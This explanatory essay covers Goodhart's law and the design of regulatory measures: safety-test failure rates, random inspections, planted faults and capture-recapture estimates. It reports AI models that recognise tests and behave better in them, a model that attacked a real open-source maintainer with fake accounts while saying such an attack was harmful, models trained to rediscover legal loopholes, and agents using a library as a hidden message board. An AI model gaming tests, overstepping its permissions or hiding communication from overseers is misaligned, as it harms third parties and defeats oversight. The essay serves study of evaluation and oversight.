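An AI developer's failure rate on a safety test is becoming a compliance measure in the same way, most openly in China, where the national standard sets pass marks. Suppose a developer's old model gave dangerous answers to 20% of a regulator's test questions and its new model to 5%. The regulator can't tell from this whether the model has improved:

| What changed | Failures on the regulator's test | Failures on new test questions of the same kind | Failures in ordinary use |
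|---|---|---|---|
| The model became safer | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The developer fitted the model to the test | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| The model recognises tests and behaves better in them | 5% | 5% | 20% |

New questions expose a model that has only learned the old ones, but they don't help with the problem in the last row, because a model that recognises tests may also recognise new ones.

Developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to, because test questions circulate online and end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the risks of contamination or "Goodharting" in its account of how the company monitors training.

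Two years earlier, researchers were more worried that models did better on safety tests simply because they were more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took dozens of language models and combined each model's scores on ordinary ability tests into one capability score. Results on many safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely followed that score. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as the result of safety work, which the researchers called safetywashing.

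Other safety tests passed this check. Resistance to some kinds of manipulation had little to do with capability, and safety scores for knowledge useful in making weapons got worse as models improved. The researchers recommended that safety research concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically. A test that correlates strongly with capability may still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful, which benefits users whatever the cause. But a developer can't cite the score as evidence of special care.

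Since then, testers have put models into long simulated tasks and watched what they did. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage. Capability also complicates these tests, but in a different way. A more capable model may score better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

### The attack on a software maintainer

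The clearest example comes from July 2026, when UK AISI was testing how well models could hack. It set Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but testers had accidentally left internet access on. When its first attempts failed, the model tried a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed and nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 test runs.

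UK AISI published its investigation in October. The full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), covers two sets of experiments, all in simulated environments.

In the first set, the researchers returned Mythos 5 to the moment before the attack and edited the summary of its work so far, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, if asked, the model usually said that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It attacked anyway in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

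Question-and-answer tests used to measure compliance can miss this problem. Mythos 5 would have passed a quiz about whether the attack was acceptable. Most of the other models tested also showed a gap between their answers and their actions, although for some it depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

The second set compared eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target, and looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped before doing so.

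| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
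| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and it was the only model that never developed and tested one.

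All three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did. They were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment.

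Some arithmetic shows how much recognition would have to explain. Let *f* be the share of runs in which a model attacks when it does not recognise the test, and *q* the share of runs in which it does recognise it. If it never attacks in a test it recognises, then

observed attack rate = (1 − q) × f

If Opus 5 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5, with f at about 60%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to score 1%. Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.5% of runs to get its score. Recognition can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the models recognised the test in almost every run. If they recognised it less often, they also became less willing to attack. Their written reasoning can't establish how often they recognised it, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

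UK AISI generated its own scenarios for the experiment, so direct training on the test is an unlikely explanation, although developers may have trained on similar scenarios. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic found the same contrast in its own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. This supports the view that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but it is still unclear why the others did better.

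Recognising an alignment test can lower a model's failure rate, but believing that everything around it is simulated can raise it, because the model may attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% failure rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

The attack rate may also rise and then fall as models become more capable. Within each company, attacks at first became more common in more capable models, from 8% to 60% at Anthropic and from 0% to 32% at OpenAI, perhaps because those models could overcome obstacles that had stopped the earlier ones. Still more capable models may then recognise the test and hold back. A low attack rate might come from a model that is too weak to attack, one that is not inclined to, or one that would attack if the situation looked less like a test.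 This pattern would be another inversion, but the evidence for it is thin, with eight models from two companies.

### Models that search for loopholes

Gaming a rule used to require a person with the time and expertise to find a gap in it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would learn to game rules on its own. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

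The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two came from real rules in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed or tried to close. The researchers removed these corrections, gave the model the original rules and the scoring system, and asked for a strategy that would score well, without asking it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated the consequences and calculated the score. Whenever a strategy exploited a gap, the system added a rule to close it, and training continued.

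On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, compared with 54% for the best method that did not retrain the model. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. Penalties up to 20 times as heavy delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the total number found. The models almost never refused the task, although they often refused when the researchers asked for loopholes directly.

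Over longer training, as new rules accumulated, some later strategies kept the same trick but described it in language that fitted the new rules. A regulator that counted violations of each new rule would have seen them disappear while the harm continued.

The 61% is limited evidence, partly because the model had probably read about some of these famous loopholes during its original training. On the 40 invented rule systems, which it could not have read about, the retrained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes, and simpler methods did as well or better. The society was also a simulation with a limited list of possible actions, and Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage. They also suggest that a regulator could have a model search a draft rule for loopholes before it takes effect, then have experts check whatever it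 finds.

### Does every target ruin its measure?

The four-hour target for emergency care in England is a counterexample to Strathern's sentence, because it changed behaviour and saved lives despite gaming. The small bonus in the multitask example also left the public better off. The useful question is when pressure on a measure stops helping, and mathematicians have made some progress on it.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends heavily on the extreme values of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. An extremely high safety score could come from extreme safety or from an extreme discrepancy, and the effect depends on which is more likely. That paper and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) together distinguish three outcomes. In the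 benign case, pushing the measure higher keeps helping the true goal. In the weak case, pushing it further doesn't help the goal, and in the strong case it does harm.

Suppose the true safety of 1,000 developers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. For 995 of them, the test score equals their true safety. The other five have trained their models on the test and score 100, although their true safety also averages 50.

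A regulator that gives the top half lighter supervision chooses well, because those 500 developers have an average safety of about 75 and the five cheats among them barely change it. A regulator that gives a prize to the top five picks all the cheats, whose average safety of 50 is no better than that of developers chosen at random. If cheating has also taken effort away from real safety work and lowered the cheats' safety to 20, the prize goes to developers much less safe than average. The same measure is used in each case, and it fails only when the regulator selects so few developers that most of them have scores far above their real safety.

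A pass mark gives developers less reason to distort their scores than a prize for the highest score does, because they gain nothing by going far above it. But those who fall just short of the mark still have a strong reason to do so, and it was times that narrowly missed the target that the English ambulance services "corrected".

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic about the training of general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so the discrepancy can grow in countless ways that the training score doesn't measure. The paper argues that the strong case is therefore a plausible default, that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, and that developers should accept a limit on how hard they optimise. The first claim is the weakest, because the proofs cover particular families of probability distributions,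 and whether real AI training resembles the harmful ones is a judgement. The claim about the breaking point is hard to rebut, because finding that point would require knowledge of the true goal that the developer lacks.

A regulator is in a somewhat better position than a developer in the middle of training, because it can check the true goal afterwards in a few cases, as the technicians in Gujarat did when they remeasured the chimneys. It can also choose measures close to the outcome. Unlike a longer safety report, a shorter wait to see a doctor helps sick patients directly, so even a hospital that cares only about its star rating does some good by cutting the wait.

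Safety tests of frontier models currently have few of these advantages. A model that attacks in 1% of test cases might attack in 60% of cases that it does not recognise as tests. Developers also have a strong incentive to get good results, which can help them release a product worth billions. The usual remedy is a second test, but this may not help if the model recognises that one too.

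## Which measures would keep their meaning?

A second measurement is most useful when nobody with a stake in the result can choose which cases it covers. The Chatbot Safety Office cannot look up the violation rate or the detection rate, but it can estimate them by inspecting companies at random and by testing its own inspectors. It can estimate the reporting rate by comparing companies' incident reports with a list that someone else has compiled.

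### Random inspections

If a regulator chooses which companies to inspect by lottery, the share with a finding reflects the whole industry, not just the companies that looked suspicious. The regulator can continue targeted inspections if it reports their results separately.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has audited random samples of individual tax returns since the 2001 tax year. It sorts returns into groups, for example by income and self-employment, and draws at random from each group. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the results feed into the US tax gap estimate, which showed that taxpayers paid about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time for 2014 to 2016. Ordinary audits could not have produced that figure, because the IRS mostly selects returns for those audits based on signs of error. U.S. Customs and Border Protection also samples import transactions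 at random. Its *Compliance Measurement (CM) Program Overview* (2008) describes annual estimates of importers' compliance going back to 1995.

Random audits are expensive, burden many honest taxpayers, and take examiners away from suspicious returns. In the earlier example of risky and safe companies, 100 targeted visits found about 40 violations and 100 random ones found about 12, so every 100 visits moved to the random sample leave about 28 more violations uncorrected. As its resources declined, the IRS cut its annual sample from about 14,000 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for 2017. The audits are also slow, and the estimate for 2014 to 2016 did not come out until October 2022.

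In one of the cheaper versions Metzenbaum describes, New Hampshire's environmental agency asked its best inspectors to name ten important practices for businesses that handle hazardous waste, then trained summer interns to check for those practices at randomly chosen sites. The state used the results to estimate the compliance rate. The visits also made many more businesses aware of the rules, because the interns reached far more sites than the state's few inspectors had.

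Massachusetts combined random inspections with self-reporting for dry cleaners, printers and photo processors. Inspectors first visited a random sample of companies to establish a baseline. Every company then had to complete a checklist and certify that it was accurate, and inspectors visited another random sample. The second round of visits showed whether each trade had improved and whether companies had filled in the checklist honestly. The Chatbot Safety Office could do the same with its testing rule.

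Companies can't easily prepare for an unannounced random visit, but a regulator can manipulate the results. It might swap an awkward company for an easier one, or send its least experienced staff to keep findings low. Publishing the selection method beforehand and letting an outside body draw the sample would prevent the swap, but the regulator could still send inexperienced staff.

### Sixty visits without a violation

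Suppose inspectors visit 60 randomly chosen companies and find no violations. If 5% of companies were breaking the rule, each visit would have a 95% chance of finding nothing, and the chance that all 60 would find nothing is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, so 60 clean visits don't rule out a violation rate of about 5%.

The general version is the "rule of three". If nothing happens in *n* random checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate that would produce a clean record 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small rates *p* is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it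 for samples above 30.

A regulator would need 300 clean visits to bring the upper limit on the violation rate down to 1%. Even then, the limit applies only to violations that inspectors would have noticed. If they miss half of all violations, 60 clean visits are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 10%.

### Testing the inspectors

A regulator can estimate its detection rate by planting faults and counting how many its inspectors find. Airport security agencies do this when they send testers through checkpoints with fake weapons. The Chatbot Safety Office could arrange with some companies to put known faults into their test records, such as a failed test marked as a pass. If inspectors find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 60%, and 30 real findings suggest about 50 violations at the companies they visited. With only 20 planted faults, though, the detection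 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the number of violations anywhere from 37 to 83.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because nobody has hidden them to avoid a penalty. If inspectors catch 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, 30 real findings represent 100 violations, but a regulator using the 60% rate would estimate only 50. Inspectors who learn which files contain the planted faults can inflate their scores, much as a model can when it recognises a test. A separate team should therefore prepare the faults and tell as few people as possible where they are.

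The same method can test other parts of a programme. The New York Comptroller's calls to the city hotline were in effect planted complaints, and required little beyond the auditors' time. A testing institute could train a model with a hidden fault and ask its evaluators to find the fault without telling them what to look for.

Repeat inspections avoid the problem of artificial faults, because a second team looks for the real ones. Suppose the first team finds 12 violations and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The first team caught 8 of the second team's 10, so its detection rate is about 80% and the true total is about 15 (12 / 0.8). The federal re-inspections of American nursing homes and the rechecks of pollution readings in Gujarat both relied on a second visit. A second visit roughly doubles the cost of an inspection, so a regulator can afford to repeat only a sample. It should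 choose that sample after the first visit, because a team that expects a check will take extra care.

IRS officials told GAO that they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so the IRS compares examiners with one another. If one examiner finds errors in 10% of randomly selected returns and another finds them in 6% of similar returns, the second probably misses some. The IRS estimates what its best examiner would have found in every audit and raises the total accordingly. This correction increased the estimate of tax that individuals under-reported in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Even in research audits, examiners were finding only about half of the estimated total.

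The correction is too small if every examiner misses the same thing, and too large if the "best" examiner reports errors that aren't there. A pilot study suggests that shared blind spots are a concern. Examiners who specialise in the very wealthy and examiners who normally do the research audits reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different possible problems. An AI regulator whose inspectors all learned from the same manual would have the same weakness, even if it sent a second team to repeat each visit.

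### Incidents that nobody reported

Companies report 20 incidents to the Office in a year. Outside researchers, journalists and hospitals independently find 15, of which 6 are also in the company reports. Companies therefore reported 6 of the 15 incidents that outsiders know about, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all the others, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. The same calculation in one step is

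total = company reports × outside finds / incidents on both lists = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The next year, company reports fall to 12. The outside list helps the Office to interpret the fall:

| | Company reports | Outside finds | On both lists | Estimated reporting rate | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 50 |
| Second year, with a large overlap | 12 | 15 | 9 | 60% | 20 |
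| Second year, with a small overlap | 12 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 80 |

In one case incidents have fallen by more than half, and in the other they have risen by 60% but companies have stopped reporting most of them.

Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied it to injuries that kept American workers off work. In Minnesota, the paper estimated that 112,251 injuries were recorded in the workers' compensation system and 117,154 in a government survey of employers, with 75,916 in both. The formula gives a total of about 173,000 injuries, of which about 20,000 were in neither.

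The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true. At some workplaces, the same person files the compensation claim and fills in the survey, and an injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor will probably reach neither system. The lists then overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimated total too small. When Boden and Ozonoff recalculated their results on the assumption that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system were five times as high if it was also in the survey, the estimated share of Minnesota's injuries that had reached at least one of the two systems fell from 87% to 67%. Estimating how strong the dependence is requires a third list or an outside assumption.

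Publicity would probably cause the same bias in AI incidents. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 dramatic and 50 obscure. Companies report 40 of the dramatic ones and 10 of the obscure ones. Outsiders find 30 dramatic and 5 obscure ones, and 24 dramatic incidents and 1 obscure incident appear on both lists. Combining the two groups gives an estimate of 50 × 35 / 25 = 70 incidents, which is 30 too few. Estimating each group separately gives the correct totals of 50 and 50, but the estimate for obscure incidents then depends on the one obscure incident that appears on both lists.

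Failing to match records has the opposite effect. If the Office doesn't realise that two descriptions refer to the same incident, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Boden's *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, a later study of California, matched records by details such as workers' names, birth dates and employers, and tested how much various problems could change the results. Dependence between the lists mattered most. An AI regulator would need similar details about each incident, such as the date, the model and the system affected, and would have to match the records before anonymising them.

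A company can game the estimate by reporting only incidents that outsiders have already exposed. This raises the overlap and makes the company look more honest than it is. The large overlap in the table could have arisen this way. To prevent this, researchers could report the incidents they find to the regulator confidentially and publish them only after the companies' reporting deadline.

The method takes little extra work if outsiders are already looking for incidents, but it is unreliable when the overlap is small. If the two lists in the last row had shared 4 incidents instead of 3, the estimate would be 60, and with 2 it would be 120.

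### Putting findings next to coverage

CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in the 2025 fiscal year, down from $10 billion the year before. This 35% fall alone doesn't show whether Americans became more honest or the IRS audited less. Less auditing probably explains most of it, because The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals and lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff. The falls in audits and revenue match only roughly, because audits can take years, so some of the revenue may still arrive, and because the IRS started 17% more audits of large companies.

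A paired measure like this takes almost no extra work to report, since a regulator already knows how many inspections it made. But the regulator can keep coverage high by replacing thorough inspections with quick ones. Reporting inspector-hours helps, but testing the detection rate is better.

The time of day when inspections happen can matter as much as their number. Metzenbaum describes a local Coast Guard office that noticed most oil spills happened at night, while it inspected only during the day. After the office moved its inspections to nighttime, spills fell. A count of inspections would not have shown that they were happening at the wrong time.

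### Limits on both sides

OSHA's review bands have an upper and a lower limit, which suits any measure that can be suspiciously good. For planted faults, the Office might set a band of 13 to 19 out of 20. It would examine its training and staffing if inspectors caught 12 or fewer, and check whether the faults were too easy or someone had leaked them if inspectors caught all 20. Inspectors who consistently catch 80% of planted faults would land outside this band by chance in about 4% of years.

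The National Audit Office recommends setting similar limits, which it calls tolerance levels, to establish in advance when managers should step in. The main drawback is the time it takes to investigate each unusual result. Staff who dislike these investigations may steer their numbers towards the middle of the band, for example by holding back some findings until January. They have less reason to do so if a result outside the band leads only to questions and doesn't affect anyone's pay.

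A target range for inspectors' findings must also move as the industry improves, as OSHA's does. Otherwise, inspectors would have to become stricter about trivial faults to stay within it.

### When to retire a measure

A regulator should state in writing which way each performance measure ought to move, under what conditions, and when it will stop using the measure. The Chatbot Safety Office's statement for one measure could read, "We expect the share of companies that file a test report to rise. After two years above 95%, we will replace this measure with outside reviewers' scores for the quality of the reports."

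Without such a rule, a regulator is tempted to keep a saturated measure because it looks good, or drop an informative one because it looks bad. The IRS was due to update its tax gap estimate in autumn 2025 but had still not done so on 19 September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026). The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, had questioned how useful the estimates were and said he was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it should not delay the existing series. He is not a neutral observer, because he started a research programme that the IRS still uses, but his argument is sound. The missing estimate covers 2023, before the staff cuts, and would have been a baseline for judging their effect.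 If the law fixed a publication date, an agency would find it harder to withhold an inconvenient estimate.

When a regulator replaces a measure, it should use the old and new versions side by side for at least a year. The National Audit Office points out that stable indicators help show trends, although circumstances sometimes require new ones. For the 2019 tax year, the IRS chose 4,000 returns by its traditional method of random sampling and 4,000 by a new method that uses AI to predict which returns are likely to contain errors. This was a good way to compare the methods, but the IRS dropped the traditional one before it had the full results.

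Retiring a measure is also risky, because companies may stop doing what it measured. An occasional random check of the old requirement would detect this at little expense.

### A river clean enough to swim in

The surest protection against inversion is to measure something for which more is better at every level, such as the share of the time that a river is safe for swimming. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the lower Charles River in Boston would be safe for swimming within ten years. As Metzenbaum recounts, the agency had little useful data of its own, but a local charity had trained volunteers to take monthly water samples at 37 places along the river. When one set of readings was worse downstream than upstream for no obvious reason, officials followed the pipes and found an illegal connection sending untreated waste into the river. They then asked towns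 to look for others. Within five years, the river was safe for swimming 59% of the time, up from 19%.

The agency missed its ten-year target, and by 2014 the figure had reached only 70%. But a rise in the figure never became a bad sign, as a rise in findings can. Outcome measures also show whether obeying the rules prevents harm, which compliance figures do not.

Regulators can game outcome measures by choosing where and when to collect data. A river agency could take its samples upstream of the sewers, and a chatbot regulator could leave out hospitals that ask patients detailed questions. It helps if someone other than the regulator collects the data, as the volunteers did.

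### Can a regulator take credit for an outcome?

Many regulators object that they don't control outcomes. Regulators interviewed for the Food Standards Agency's *Good Practice Regulatory Change* (2023) said that the benefits of protecting workers from long-term illness can take decades to show up in the data, and that outside changes in fast-moving sectors such as technology make it hard to tell whether a new programme worked. They recommended also using proxies that respond sooner, such as behaviour and attitudes.

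In a 2010 review of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, the National Audit Office rated each performance measure from 1, if Ofcom influenced it more than anything else did, to 3, if it mostly depended on other factors. Readers could then concentrate on the measures that Ofcom influenced most. But a regulator has most influence over its own outputs, such as inspections, so an assessment that used only measures rated 1 would go back to counting those outputs. The ratings are more useful for deciding how much credit or blame a regulator deserves than for deciding which measures to publish.

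If there are enough companies, a regulator can measure its influence directly with an experiment. The Office could send its guide to 100 of its 200 companies at random and later inspect 50 from each half. If 10 of the 50 companies with the guide were breaking the rule, compared with 20 of the 50 without it, the guide probably helped, because a change in the economy or the technology would have affected both halves. The American environmental agency has supported such randomised trials, including one with car repair shops. An experiment can't show how much of a national fall in injuries the regulator caused, and the regulator should not claim that it does.

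### Rare disasters and few developers

Regulators should not wait to count catastrophes, and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk over those 50 developer-years could still be as high as 6% per developer per year, or about one catastrophe every three years across all five.

A regulator therefore has to measure events that could lead to a catastrophe. The National Audit Office calls measures that give early warning "lead indicators" and cites hospital staffing and maintenance spending as examples. For a frontier developer, a good candidate is how long the company takes to notice that a model has left its permitted environment or got around a restriction. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agents were using a software library as a message board. A regulator could also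 stage unannounced drills, in which a harmless program imitates an escaping agent, and record how quickly staff respond.

The weak point is the link between the warning signs and the disaster. Fewer small escapes might mean models are safer, or that more capable models are better at avoiding notice. Drills help because the regulator knows that an escape took place. But they can't show how a company would cope with something nobody thought to rehearse.

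There are so few developers that a trend in their violation rate is nearly meaningless. With five companies, one violation moves the rate by 20 percentage points. But a regulator can inspect all five every year and describe what it found at each, which makes some other statistics unnecessary. It could never do this for 5 million small businesses. Confidentiality is harder to protect, since readers can often guess which of the five companies an anonymous summary describes.

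Random sampling can still work within a company. If a regulator drew 300 test runs at random from a developer's logs and found no unauthorised actions, it could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that such actions occurred in at most about 1% of the logged runs. The developer could leave some runs out of the logs, so the regulator should compare the logs with records of computer use. A clean sample from this year's models would also be poor evidence about next year's.

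### Models that change every few months

By the time a regulator has three years of data, developers may have replaced their models several times. The IRS has a slower version of this problem. It projected the tax gap for 2021 at $688 billion, but it generally assumed that people still complied at the rates its auditors had found for 2014 to 2016. The projection could grow with the economy but could not show whether people had become more honest. An AI regulator that applied last year's failure rates to this year's models would make the same assumption, with less justification because models change faster than taxpayers' behavior.

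A regulator can make its metrics more stable by measuring duties that apply to every model. Whether a developer ran the required tests, and how quickly it noticed an incident, mean much the same thing from one model to the next. When the regulator has to change a safety test, it can run the old and new versions on the same model. Suppose an old model fails 10% of the old test and 20% of the new one, and its successor fails 12% of the new one. If only the 10% and 12% were published, the failure rate would appear to have risen, although it fell from 20% to 12% on the new test.

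This approach fails when a new model does things that no earlier model could, because there is no old result to compare. The regulator should then start a new series and admit that it has no trend yet. It could also label its early results provisional and revise them as more data arrive. Johnson describes a similar plan for the IRS's tax gap projections and compares it with how statisticians revise early national income figures.

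### Three years of falling findings

The OECD reviewed environmental regulators in ten countries and concluded that no single set of indicators suits every authority. The scorecard below is one possible set, for an invented regulator called the AI Advice Authority, which oversees 1,000 companies whose chatbots give medical or financial advice. Each year an outside team plants 20 faults in companies' test records, and these faults don't count towards the findings.

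| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | What the authority wrote in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from all inspections | 84 | 52 | 22 | No preferred direction |
| Random inspections | 100 | 100 | 100 | Stays at 100 |
| Findings from random inspections | 24 | 12 | 8 | Falls, if detection is steady |
| Targeted inspections | 100 | 100 | 50 | Stays at 100 |
| Findings from targeted inspections | 60 | 40 | 14 | No preferred direction |
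| Planted faults found, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 8 | Stays between 13 and 19 |
| Estimated companies breaking the rule | 300 | 150 | 200 | Falls |
| Incidents that companies reported | 24 | 27 | 18 | No preferred direction |
| Incidents that outsiders found | 20 | 20 | 24 | No preferred direction |
| Incidents on both lists | 8 | 15 | 9 | No preferred direction |
| Estimated incidents | 60 | 36 | 48 | Falls |
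| Hospital cases per million users | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | Falls |
| Companies that filed a test report | 88% | 97% | 98% | Rises; retire after two years above 95% |

The authority estimates how many companies break the rule by dividing the share of random inspections that find a violation by the share of planted faults that inspectors find. In the first year this gives 24% / 80% = 30%, or 300 companies.

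Findings fell by 38% in the second year, and the other measures suggest that companies were complying better. Inspectors made as many visits as before and caught the same share of planted faults, but found half as many violations in the random sample. Hospital cases also fell. Companies reported more incidents, but the share of incidents reported by outsiders that companies had also reported rose from 40% to 75%, so the estimated total fell.

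Findings fell again in the third year, by 58%, this time because the authority halved its targeted inspections and its inspectors missed more faults. They caught only 8 of the 20 planted faults, far below the band. At the old detection rate, the same 150 visits would have produced about 44 findings instead of 22. Companies also reported a third fewer incidents, mostly because they reported a smaller share of those that occurred.

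The rise in violations in the third year is less certain. The estimate of 200 companies is based on eight findings and eight planted faults, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 470. Hospital cases and estimated incidents both increased, which makes a rise more likely. Even without that evidence, the authority couldn't present the fall to 22 findings as an achievement, because the drop in detection was enough to produce most of it. The authority should first find out why its inspectors are missing so much, for instance whether experienced staff have left, and repeat some of the year's inspections with a different team.

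The share of companies that filed a test report is the only measure that improved every year, and it has now been above 95% for two years. The authority must retire this measure under its own rule. In the fourth year, outside reviewers will start grading the quality of the reports, and the authority will publish both figures so that readers can compare them.
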